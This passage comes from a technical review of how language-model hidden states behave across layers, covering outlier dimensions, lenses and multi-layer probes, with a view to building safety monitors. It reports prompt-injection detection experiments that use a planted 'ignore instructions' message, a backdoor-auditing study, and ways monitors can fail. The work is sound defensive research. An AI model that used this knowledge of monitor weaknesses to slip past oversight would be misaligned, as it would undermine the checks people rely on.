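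By this definition the models had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in the last layer, out of 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates. Most of these were not outliers in earlier layers. In six of the eight models the last layer also had many more outliers than the layers before it. Macocco and colleagues then compared each model's accuracy at predicting the next token with and without these coordinates:

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with outliers set to zero |
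|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%, so in most of the models the outliers matter for prediction. They seem to make common words more likely. Without its outliers, Pythia predicted 11,116 different tokens across the passages instead of 7,504. With only the outliers kept and everything else zeroed, Pythia predicted 195 different tokens and chose "the" for nearly a third of all passages.

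The outliers act like a constant bonus for common words, which the other coordinates override when the context calls for a rarer one. Macocco and colleagues looked at passages where Pythia predicted "States" and split each word's logit into the part from the outliers and the part from all other coordinates. The outliers still added about 5 to the logit of "the", roughly as much as when "the" was the right answer, but the other coordinates gave "States" a larger boost.

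OPT, Gemma and StableLM don't follow this pattern. In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions to the logits roughly cancel, which explains why removing them has so little effect. StableLM loses a lot of accuracy without its outliers, but they don't favour common words, and their role is unclear.

Some of the jump at the last layer may also come from where the states are measured. Macocco and colleagues multiply their last-layer states directly by the unembedding to get logits, so these states, unlike middle-layer states, have already gone through the final normalisation, which multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. In Pythia, 16 of the 52 unusually large weights fall on outlier dimensions. When comparing layers, it helps to know whether the software returns the last state before or after normalisation. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, since in Llama-3-8B the extreme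 values seem to come from the last feed-forward part alone.

Zeroing outliers lowers Qwen's accuracy by a third, although the 2021 paper concluded that such coordinates do not dominate behaviour. The results differ partly because Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one coordinate at a time, while Macocco and colleagues zeroed up to 38 together. The 2021 conclusion also allows for outliers that matter without dominating. One GPT-2 coordinate would need about three quarters of the total influence on predictions to dominate them as it dominates similarity, and a coordinate with far less influence can still matter. In the 2021 tests, zeroing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one. The models also differ, since OPT and Gemma, unlike Qwen, behave much as GPT-2 did.

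The two results are also compatible because a coordinate can strongly affect the output while carrying almost no information about the input. Suppose a coordinate is 10 on every token, and its unembedding weight for "the" is 0.5. It then adds 5 to the logit of "the" everywhere. Setting it to zero would spoil many predictions, but a probe could learn nothing about the text from it because its value never changes. Real outliers vary somewhat, but this idealised example is close to how Macocco and colleagues describe them.

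This makes the view harder to separate from the one about next-word prediction. The outliers in the last layer distort comparisons, as Timkey and van Schijndel found, but in at least five of the eight models they exist because they help predict the next word. In Pythia they appeared early in training, around step 3,000 or 4,000 of 143,000. The model had already learned to favour common words by then, so the outliers took over a function that the network had previously performed in another way.

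### Massive activations

A different kind of extreme value occurs in the middle layers, on only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a *massive activation* as a value in a hidden state that is larger than 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median size in that state. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, these occur in two coordinates and on two tokens, the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. The largest is around 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. They appear suddenly at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

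Sun, Chen and colleagues also found that setting four of these numbers to zero at layer 2 cut the model's average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 69% to 37%, while setting them to their usual averages left it at 69%. The model relies on these values, but they don't depend on what the text is about. The same comparison would be informative for the last-layer outliers, which Macocco and colleagues only set to zero. If those outliers act as a constant bonus, replacing them with their averages should do much less damage than zeroing them.

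The huge vector on Llama 2's first token, which the last few layers erase, is an example of a massive activation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in seven Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the extreme values, and a few blocks near the end cancel them by adding the opposite values. In between, normalisation shrinks everything else in the state so much that the next layer receives nearly identical inputs for all the affected tokens.

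Massive activations make the middle layers extreme on a few tokens, while outlier dimensions make the last layer extreme on most tokens. Only outlier dimensions can explain why random words have similar activations. If one token in every 128 has a massive activation, only about one random pair in 16,000 contains two such tokens, which is far too few to affect the average similarity. Massive activations and outlier dimensions also seem to use different coordinates. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 and 25 coordinates, respectively, that were large across many tokens, and none of these had massive activations.

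Researchers still disagree about exactly how massive activations arise. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to a single layer, after which their direction barely changes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe early feed-forward parts that square and amplify one input direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) also points to a feed-forward part, but reports that an assumption behind an earlier 2026 explanation holds for only a few models.

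Better evidence that models can do without massive activations comes from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. The standard design produced values of about 3,800. An extra normalisation step at the output of each block cut that to 520, and a variant cut it to 92, without making the model any worse at predicting text. A new model may not have massive activations, so a developer should check for them.

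### Is anisotropy built into transformers?

If every transformer must have states that point the same way, developers can only correct for it afterwards. Ethayarajh suspected something like this, suggesting that anisotropy is inherent to the way models take context into account, or at least a by-product of it. The main rival explanation is word frequency. During training, the gradient for token i's row of the unembedding is

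∂loss/∂w_i = (p_i − y_i) z

where z is the final normalised state and y_i is 1 if token i came next and 0 otherwise. A rare token almost never comes next, so nearly every update pushes its row a little further away from the current z. If the states already share a common direction, the rows of all rare tokens drift the opposite way together. In models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the drift then reaches the input as well.

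Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that this explanation is incomplete. They found that average similarity in models that read and predict single characters or bytes, which have no long list of rare words, was at least as high as in ordinary language models. Similarity was also high in speech models, where every layer averaged 0.2 or more, and in most of the image transformers they tried. Image networks without attention mostly had values near zero.

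Godey and colleagues propose that attention causes the drift. To focus sharply on one token, an attention head needs some very large scores. It computes each score by multiplying two vectors, called the query and the key. The scores can grow large more easily if the queries have a large component in common and the keys do too. In a BERT-style model, the average query and average key moved along a common line during training, while attention became sharper. Even an untrained block made its outputs slightly more alike than its inputs.

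The title of their paper is stronger than the evidence. One image transformer, MiT, had almost no anisotropy and another, ViT, had little, so attention doesn't always produce it. An earlier version, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), says only that it may be an inherent property of attention. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) again attribute anisotropy partly to token frequency. They found that in the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, the embeddings of common tokens moved less during training than those of rare ones, and they argue that this, together with the way training strengthens certain directions, favours anisotropy. They also warn against treating anisotropy as only a defect, since concentrating on a few directions may help models generalise.

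Both causes probably contribute, but neither explains much about the last layers in particular. GPT-2's middle layers also use attention and are trained on the same text, yet their average similarity is about 0.5, compared with 0.9 at the end. The outliers that promote common words are a more likely cause of that gap because they mostly appear in the last layers, but nobody in these studies has tested whether they cause the rise in GPT-2.

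Researchers also dispute whether anisotropy always comes from a few coordinates, as Timkey and van Schijndel's results suggest. In *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023) found that it doesn't. They averaged each sentence's hidden states and measured the similarity between random sentences. In the output layer of XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, the average similarity was 0.99, and one coordinate supplied 0.89 of that. In multilingual BERT it was 0.61, but no coordinate supplied more than 0.03. Averaging over each sentence probably raises both similarities, but it doesn't explain why a single coordinate supplies most of the similarity only in XLM-R.

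A direction shared by all the states need not line up with any one coordinate. The vector (10, 0, 0, 0) has the same length as (5, 5, 5, 5), and adding either one to every state pulls the states together, but only the first creates an obvious outlier coordinate. The strongest form of the view, that a few coordinates always explain the effect, is therefore false. This does not rule out a weaker version, in which a few *directions* cause most of the effect.

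### What this means for monitors

Extreme coordinates cause the most trouble for a monitor that relies directly on similarity. A developer might store the hidden states of known hacking requests and flag any new request whose cosine similarity to one of them is high enough. With raw states from GPT-2's final layer, two unrelated tokens score 0.89 on average, and the differences between scores depend mainly on three coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to a token's position at the start of the text, so the monitor could end up matching requests by their punctuation.

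Standardising the states first should fix most of this, but it's better to leave first tokens out of the sample used to compute the means and standard deviations, because their massive activations distort both. A value of 2,500 on one token in 128 gives its coordinate a standard deviation of about 220, and dividing by 220 shrinks the ordinary values in that coordinate to almost nothing. It's also better to leave out the first token when a monitor averages hidden states over a prompt. A single value of 2,500 adds 25 to the average of a 100-token prompt but only 2.5 to that of a 1,000-token prompt, so the monitor would otherwise partly measure prompt length.

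When a shared direction is spread over many coordinates, as in multilingual BERT, subtracting the average still removes the constant part, but dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation doesn't remove large variation along that direction. *Whitening* does, by rescaling the states so that they vary equally in every direction. Hämmerl and colleagues found that such corrections, or just zeroing the outliers, made a multilingual model better at matching sentences with their translations. A version of the model trained specifically to compare sentences did much better still.

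Linear probes are less vulnerable. A probe on standardised states computes

Σ_i w_i (x_i − μ_i)/σ_i + b = Σ_i (w_i/σ_i) x_i + b′

where b′ is a new constant. The right-hand side is a linear probe on the raw states, so whatever one can read, the other can read too. Extreme coordinates therefore can't make a property linearly unreadable. If the best possible linear probe does worse at the last layer than in the middle, the outliers are not the reason.

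In practice, training doesn't find the best possible probe, and the scale of the coordinates affects how close it gets. Developers usually penalise the sum of the squared weights to stop the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training data. Suppose the property shifts one coordinate by 0.1. For that shift to change the probe's score by 1, the weight has to be 10, which adds 100 to the sum. An outlier that varies by 10 can change the score just as much with a weight of 0.1, which adds only 0.01. So the penalty pushes the probe away from the useful coordinate and towards the outlier. Standardising removes this bias. It also makes the same penalty equally strong at every layer. Otherwise its strength varies, partly because hidden states grow longer with depth.

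A difference-of-means probe has no penalty, but outliers can hurt it even more. The constant part of an outlier cancels when one class average is subtracted from the other, so the harm comes from its variation. Suppose one coordinate carries the property. Its averages in the two classes differ by 1, and its standard deviation is 1. An outlier coordinate is unrelated to the property but has a standard deviation of 10. With 100 examples per class, the outlier's two averages typically differ by about 1.4 by chance, so the probe gives it a weight of 1.4 and the useful coordinate a weight of 1. The outlier then adds noise of about 14 to a score whose real difference between the classes is only 1. If the values follow a bell curve, the AUROC is about 0.52, barely better than guessing. Standardising the coordinates first raises it to about 0.76 on the same data.

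A drop in the accuracy of unscaled probes at the last layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer has lost information. A drop that remains after standardising each layer separately is stronger evidence. Standardisation doesn't make a probe trained at one layer usable at another, because the directions along which the states vary also change with depth.

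## The view that late and middle layers hold the same content in different coordinates

Since directions change with depth, middle and late layers may hold much the same content in different coordinates. If so, one fixed transformation per layer would convert between those coordinates.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains why a network might hold the same content in different coordinates in its middle and late layers. The architecture doesn't fix which direction a layer must use for a concept. A middle layer can use whatever direction suits the layers that use the concept next, and only the last layers have to align with the unembedding.

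Suppose the toy model's middle layers swap its two coordinates, so that a state that ends up as (2, 1) is (1, 2) halfway through. Again without normalisation, the logit lens on (1, 2) gives "maybe" a probability of 0.71, although the model is about to answer "yes". Swapping the two numbers before applying the lens gives the right answer. Probes have the same problem. In the last layer, the truth probe with weights (4, 0) separates true statements at (2, 1) from false ones at (−2, 1). In the middle, those states are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the probe can't separate them because it gives both a score of 4. A probe trained on the middle states would find the weights (0, 4) and separate them as well as the original probe does in the last layer.

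More generally, suppose the late state is Ah + b, where h is the middle state, A is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. This is an *affine map*. A linear probe on the late state then computes

w · (Ah + b) + c = (Aᵀw) · h + c′

which is a linear probe on the middle state with different weights. If A is invertible, the conversion works in the other direction too. The best linear probes would then be equally good at both depths, and a probe that failed when someone moved it from layer 16 to layer 32 would tell us nothing about lost information. The outlier view is roughly the special case in which A only rescales individual coordinates.

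Real layers aren't affine maps, since attention brings in information from other tokens and the feed-forward parts are nonlinear. How closely can an affine map approximate them?

### Where the logit lens goes wrong

Belrose and colleagues collected cases where the logit lens fails on middle layers, which suggests that those layers don't yet use the output's coordinates. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, the lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 of 32. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read rather than a plausible next token.

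That last failure may occur because some models use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. In these models, the vector that enters the network for "cat" is also the row used to score "cat" at the end. The dot product of a vector with itself is large, so an early state that is still mostly embedding will score the input token highly. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, saw the same thing in the early layers of Mamba, a language model without attention, and gave this explanation.

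The lens's predictions can be biased even where they look sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability the lens gave each token over a large sample of text, and compared these averages with the model's own. A lens could be wrong about many individual tokens and still get the averages right. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two sets of averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means the lens gave the tokens the model favours about 16 to 32 times too little probability (as a geometric average). The same measure gives only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of the 160-million- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models.

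Bias like this makes the layer-by-layer predictions hard to interpret. If the lens assigns too low a probability to "the" throughout the middle layers, that probability will rise towards the last layers on almost any text, and the rise will look like a change in the model's prediction.

### Representational drift

*Representational drift* is Belrose and colleagues' term for a feature's tendency to be represented differently at different layers. To look for it in Pythia 12B, they computed each layer's covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. They compared layers by taking the cosine similarity of these matrices, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers.

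Two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from there on. With those two removed, the similarity between two layers falls smoothly as they get farther apart. The covariance often changes sharply at the final layer.

Outliers can't fully explain the drift in covariance, because it remains without them. But the drift doesn't prove that the content stays the same. If a layer deletes one feature and writes a new one somewhere else, the covariance changes just as it would if the layer had moved a single feature. Telling the two cases apart requires trying to translate one layer's coordinates into the other's.

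### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a learned affine map, which Belrose and colleagues call a *translator*, in front of the logit lens:

TunedLens(h(l)) = W_U Norm(A_l h(l) + b_l)

Each layer has its own A_l and b_l, which fix different problems. The logit lens treats the contribution of the remaining layers as zero. If those layers add something similar on every token, the average of what they add is a better estimate, and b_l can supply it. A_l corrects for the drift by moving each feature from the direction used at layer l to the direction used by the unembedding.

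The training leaves the model frozen and adjusts only the translators. For each token, the loss is the KL divergence from the model's final probabilities p to the lens's probabilities q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The probe is trained to predict the model's own output rather than the actual next word in the text. A probe trained on the actual next word could learn things about language that the model itself hadn't computed.

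Every translator starts as the identity (A_l = I, b_l = 0), so the lens begins as the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 65 million tokens in total. Belrose and colleagues could train a full set in under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs. In 2026, *Making LLMs Say What They Think* successfully applied the same recipe to three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

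The tuned lens had far less bias than the logit lens and lower perplexity on models of up to 20 billion parameters. Perplexity is e to the power of the average loss, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Paulo and colleagues found the same improvement at every layer of Mamba and RWKV, neither of which uses attention, so the improvement doesn't depend on the transformer's design.

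How much correction does a layer need? A newer version of the method gives some idea. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, restrict each translator to the identity plus a change of limited *rank*, meaning that it can alter the state along only so many directions. They tried this on GPT-2 Small, whose states have 768 coordinates:

| Rank of the correction | KL from the model's output, average of 12 layers | KL at the last layer they translated |
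|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.076 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.055 |
| 64 | 0.60 | 0.043 |
| Unrestricted | 0.54 | 0.041 |

Near the output, a correction along one direction plus a constant gets close to the model's final prediction. Earlier layers need many more directions, and even an unrestricted translator leaves a sizeable gap there, as would be expected if those layers haven't finished computing the prediction. Limiting the number of directions also makes the method practical on large models. Unrestricted translators at six points in every layer of Llama-3.3-70B would need 388 GB of memory for the training state alone, compared with 6.1 GB at rank 64.

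### Moving translators between layers and models

A translator trained for one layer often works on its neighbours. Belrose and colleagues measured the *transfer penalty*, the increase in loss when they used the translator for layer l on the states of layer l′. In Pythia 12B, the penalty was low for nearby layers. Across all pairs of layers, it had a rank correlation of −0.78 with covariance similarity, so translators tended to transfer better between layers whose states vary in similar ways.

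A translator did worse when it was trained on a layer with the outlier dimensions and applied to a layer without them than in the reverse case, probably because it had learned to compensate for dimensions that the new layer lacked.

This suggests that a probe trained on one middle layer can be used on another one or two layers away without harm, but is likely to fail if moved to the end of the model. The final layer is the worst place to reuse a probe from another layer, because the covariance changes most abruptly there.

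Belrose and colleagues also trained translators on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and used them, unchanged, on Vicuna, a chatbot made by fine-tuning that model. On conversations, the LLaMA translators did as well as translators trained on Vicuna itself. On general web text, they were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output. Fine-tuning had evidently changed the coordinates little. A company that updates its models often might therefore be able to reuse its translators, though Vicuna's fine-tuning was light by current standards and this is only one pair of models.

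### Checking that the model uses the same directions

A translator could predict the model's output well from features that only correlate with the ones the model uses. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues developed *causal basis extraction*, which finds the directions that most influence the lens's output and then checks whether they also influence the model's.

To erase a direction v (a vector of length 1), they replace the state's component along it with the average over many texts. If h̄ is the average state, then

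h′ = h + (v · (h̄ − h)) v

The *influence* of v is the average KL divergence between the output before and after the erasure. The algorithm searches for the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. As with the outlier dimensions, setting the component to zero could do damage just by removing a constant.

They then erased the same directions inside the model and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. But even directions with almost no influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. They had erased each direction at every token, so some of this change could come through attention, which the lens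 can't capture.

In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from a different text, then compared how the lens's probabilities and the model's changed. The two changed in more similar ways at later layers, and at every layer the tuned lens's changes were somewhat closer to the model's than the logit lens's were.

These results are good evidence that the translators find something real. But the results only concern the directions the model uses to predict the next word, and a monitor may need other directions.

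### Detecting prompt injections

Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to monitor for *prompt injections*, which are pieces of text that try to make a model ignore its instructions and follow an attacker's. They expected an injection to detectably change how predictions develop from layer to layer, because earlier work had found that false examples in a prompt affect a model's late predictions more than its early ones.

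They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine datasets, with and without an added message telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. At each layer, they recorded the log-probability the lens gave each possible answer, and they joined these into one list per question. Standard outlier detectors, fitted only on normal prompts, scored how unusual each list was. One of them, the *local outlier factor*, compares how crowded the space is around a point with how crowded it is around the point's neighbours.

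The baseline used no lens. It took the hidden state from the middle layer and measured its distance from the states of normal prompts. These are the AUROCs, with the local outlier factor as the detector for both lenses:

| Dataset | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle-layer baseline | Model's accuracy, normal → injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0% |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0% |
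| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0% |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |

The tuned lens scored perfectly on five datasets, where the logit lens averaged 0.74. Some of that gap came from the choice of detector. With a different detector, an isolation forest, the logit lens scored 0.78 to 0.95 on the same five. The baseline, which used a single layer and no translators, did at least as well as the tuned lens on every dataset except ARC-Challenge.

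The advantage over the logit lens also hasn't held up on other models. Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same attack, the same nine datasets and one more. They averaged the results over the five easy datasets and over all ten:

| Model and datasets | Logit lens | Ordinary tuned lens | Rank-64 tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, five easy | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
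| GPT-2 Small, all ten | 0.844 | 0.846 | 0.834 |
| Llama-3-8B, five easy | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3-8B, all ten | 0.920 | 0.898 | 0.893 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, five easy | 0.999 | not trained | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, all ten | 0.862 | not trained | 0.889 |

They conclude that the large gap in 2023 seems specific to Pythia. The trained lens did help the 70-billion-parameter model on some harder datasets, raising the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.80 on ARC-Easy and from 0.56 to 0.67 on SciQ. On Llama-3-8B, though, the plain logit lens had the best average of the three methods.

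Neither experiment is much like real monitoring. Both used one fixed attack message and gave the detector a list of possible answers to follow, which a chatbot's users don't supply. Pettyjohn and colleagues also added the model's final probabilities to the detector's input. On a typical dataset, the attack switched the answer to the planted one in 93% of cases with Llama-3-8B and in every case with the larger model, so the detector may have gotten much of its information from the output alone. The results support the claim that injections disturb the path of predictions, but it isn't clear that translating the coordinates is what makes the disturbance visible.

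### A lens that doesn't aim at the output

Training a translator to match the final output encourages it to predict that output directly, skipping intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) show this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one prompt, the model reaches the answer "red" through the intermediate step "Mars". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of depth onwards, while "Mars" appears only lower in its ranked list of tokens, if at all.

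Their alternative, the *Jacobian lens*, needs no training. It measures how a small change to the state at layer l changes the final states, on average over about a thousand texts:

J_l = average of ∂h_t′(L) / ∂h_t(l), over texts and positions t′ ≥ t

The matrix J_l then replaces the translator, with no constant term. Because the average includes later positions, the lens also captures what a state contributes to later words, which the tuned lens is not trained to show. On the "Mars" prompt, the J_l lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increases.

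Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken concept the model had to compute. The Jacobian lens recovered the concepts best on all six sets, and the tuned lens recovered them worst. On multi-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for such a concept changed the output about twice as much as erasing the direction from either of the other two lenses. The ranking was reversed for predicting the output, which the tuned lens did best at every depth.

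The comparison also shows where in the network the coordinates change. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it depends heavily on depth:

| Depth | What the lenses show |
|---|---|
| 0–33% | None gives meaningful concepts, and the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity |
| 38–58% | The Jacobian lens finds concepts that the logit lens mostly misses |
| 62–92% | The logit lens finds many of the same concepts, and the two increasingly agree |
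| Last few layers | All three agree, and show the next token |

In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant b_l, which is added to every state. This improves the average prediction without translating the state. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used tuned lenses to argue that early layers predict common words and later layers replace them with rarer ones that fit the context. The role of b_l casts some doubt on that finding, because a constant that favours common words would produce much the same readings even if the early layers weren't predicting anything.

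The evidence supports this view between 38% and 58% of the model's depth, where a lens that applies a fixed matrix recovers concepts that the logit lens misses. Over this range, the average cosine similarity between the two lenses' directions for the same word rises from near zero to about 0.7, so the coordinates are changing.

The view explains less about the later layers. By the last few, the coordinates are nearly those of the output, so a translator has almost nothing to correct. The content at the top of the list still changes there, as the next word replaces the unspoken concepts. In this model at least, different coordinates can explain why a probe from 40% of depth fails at 95%, but not why the state at 95% differs from the one at 80%.

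The last layer may still be a special case. Gurnee and colleagues normally end their calculation one layer early because including the final block sometimes added noise to the readings. They suggest that this block mostly calibrates the prediction and holds less meaning. This would fit the sharp change in covariance that Belrose and colleagues saw at the end of the models they studied.

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a more practical test by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B to contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They took the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed each layer's weights, then converted the same directions into words with the logit lens and with the J++-lens, a refined version of the Jacobian lens. The J++-lens ranked a word naming the backdoor higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and placed one in its top ten in 11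 of them. The ordinary Jacobian lens also gave better rankings within single layers in 10 of the 12, but it promoted the same irrelevant words at many layers, so its combined ranking was rarely better. The result shows that the right coordinates can make a direction readable, although an auditor wouldn't know which word to look for.

All these lenses describe a state in terms of single tokens, which leaves out a good deal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a reader who sees "photo" in a list can't tell whether the concept is photography or "photoperiodism". Tokens that represent parts of an image are even harder to interpret. *LatentLens* (2026) applied the tuned lens to such tokens in four combinations of language and vision models. The tuned lens beat the logit lens on one of them, by 1.8 percentage points. On another, the share of interpretable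 readings fell by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31.

### What a good translation leaves open

If a tuned lens matched the model's output perfectly, the translated middle state would have to equal the final state after normalisation, because the next-token probabilities determine the normalised final state, except possibly along one direction. An affine map of the middle state would then recover everything in the last layer that a linear probe could use.

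A monitor near the output needs the opposite guarantee, that whatever was in the middle is still there at the end. The tuned lens can't provide it. Give the toy model's middle state a third number that records whether the request is about malware, and let the later layers swap the first two numbers and delete the third. The translator

A = (0 1 0; 1 0 0; 0 0 0)

matches the final output exactly. It is also not invertible, and no probe on the final state could recover the third number. The training loss gives no warning, because it never asks about malware.

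The causal tests have the same limitation, since they start from directions that influence the lens's output. Translators are also imperfect in practice, so they don't fully establish even the first half of the claim. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) adds that lens readings show how accessible a prediction is at a given depth, but don't identify the layers that compute it.

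A better test would be to fit a map in the other direction, from the final state back to the middle one, and see whether the original probe still works on the reconstructed state. For a single property, a developer could more simply train a new linear probe on the late layer with the same labelled examples. If the later layers have only moved the property to another direction, the new probe can learn that direction without a map.

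## The view that a monitor should read many layers at once

Instead of choosing one layer to probe, a developer can train a monitor on the hidden states from every layer, and training can determine which ones help. On this view, the developer doesn't need to know whether the middle and last layers hold different content or the same content in different coordinates.

### The case against choosing one layer

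The best layer depends on the model and the property, so a rule like "use the middle" will sometimes be wrong. Probes for hallucination, for example, worked best before the halfway point in one model and after it in two others. A developer can search for the best layer using existing examples, but a different layer may work better on new attacks.

Several layers together can also beat the best one. Suppose two layers each give a score that averages 1.5 higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. If the scores follow a bell curve, each layer has an AUROC of 0.86. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Averaging the two scores multiplies the gap between the classes, measured in standard deviations, by

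√(2 / (1 + ρ))

The AUROC rises to 0.93 if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), but only to 0.87 if ρ is 0.8. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so their errors are probably highly correlated, and combining layers that are far apart should raise the AUROC more.

Comparing layers can also give a monitor information that it couldn't get from either layer alone. Suppose a coordinate has the value x after layer 16, where x varies widely between prompts for unrelated reasons. Later layers then add 1 if the request is harmful and subtract 1 if it isn't. The monitor can learn little about harm from the late value alone, but subtracting the early value from it gives exactly 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one.

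### How a many-layer probe works

The simplest design joins the states of all the layers into one long vector and trains a linear probe on it:

score = Σ_l w_l · h(l) + b

Another design trains a separate probe on each layer, then trains a small classifier to combine their scores:

score = Σ_l a_l (w_l · h(l) + b_l) + b

This also multiplies out to a weighted sum of all the coordinates, so a joined probe could reproduce it. But here each w_l is trained to work alone, and only the numbers a_l (32 of them in a 32-layer model) depend on how the layers fit together. That reduces the risk of fitting chance patterns, but it would miss the subtraction in the example above, because nothing in training on layer 16 alone would lead a probe to give x any weight.

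A third option is to let the input decide what counts. An *attention probe* does this for tokens. If y_j is the state of token j, usually after a small neural network has transformed it, the probe computes

score = Σ_j exp(q · y_j) (v · y_j) / Σ_j exp(q · y_j)

where q determines how much each token counts and v determines its score. Kramár and colleagues use probes like this at a single layer. In principle the sums could run over every pair of layer and token, but directions change with depth, so each layer would probably need its own q and v. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, tried a different design that depends on the input. They used an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step, and gave it the change in the hidden state from each layer to the next.

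For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, the designs need roughly these numbers of weights:

| Design | Weights |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 4,096 |
| Linear probe on all layers joined | 131,072 |
| One linear probe per layer, scores combined | 131,104 |
| Attention probe on one layer, with the network and 10 heads Kramár and colleagues use | 420,000 |
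| LSTM across layers, as in Sim and Park | 4.5 million |

An elaborate probe on one layer can therefore have more weights than a linear probe on all of them.

All the linear designs take little compute. A linear probe needs about two operations per weight, or 262,000 per token for all 32 layers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, which is 30,000 times as many. The server doesn't have to hold all the layers' states at once, because it can add each layer's term to the total as soon as that layer finishes.

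The extra layers add more overhead during training. Saving one layer's states for 10 million tokens takes about 82 GB at two bytes per number, and saving all 32 layers' states takes 2.6 TB. Kramár and colleagues save their states to disk, which works well for one layer. Cunningham and colleagues found that moving all layers' states in and out of storage took far longer than recomputing them, so they rerun the language model during training.

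### Tests on unfamiliar benchmarks

Sim and Park compared several designs on nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. The probes had to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones using the states of the prompt's last token, before the model answered. To imitate distribution shift, Sim and Park trained on six safety benchmarks and tested on a seventh, holding out each in turn. They also chose the best single layer using only the six training benchmarks. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the nine models:

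| Held-out benchmark | Best single layer | All layers, linear probes | All layers, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.733 |
| ToxicChat | 0.751 | 0.799 | 0.877 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.870 | 0.900 | 0.906 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.937 |
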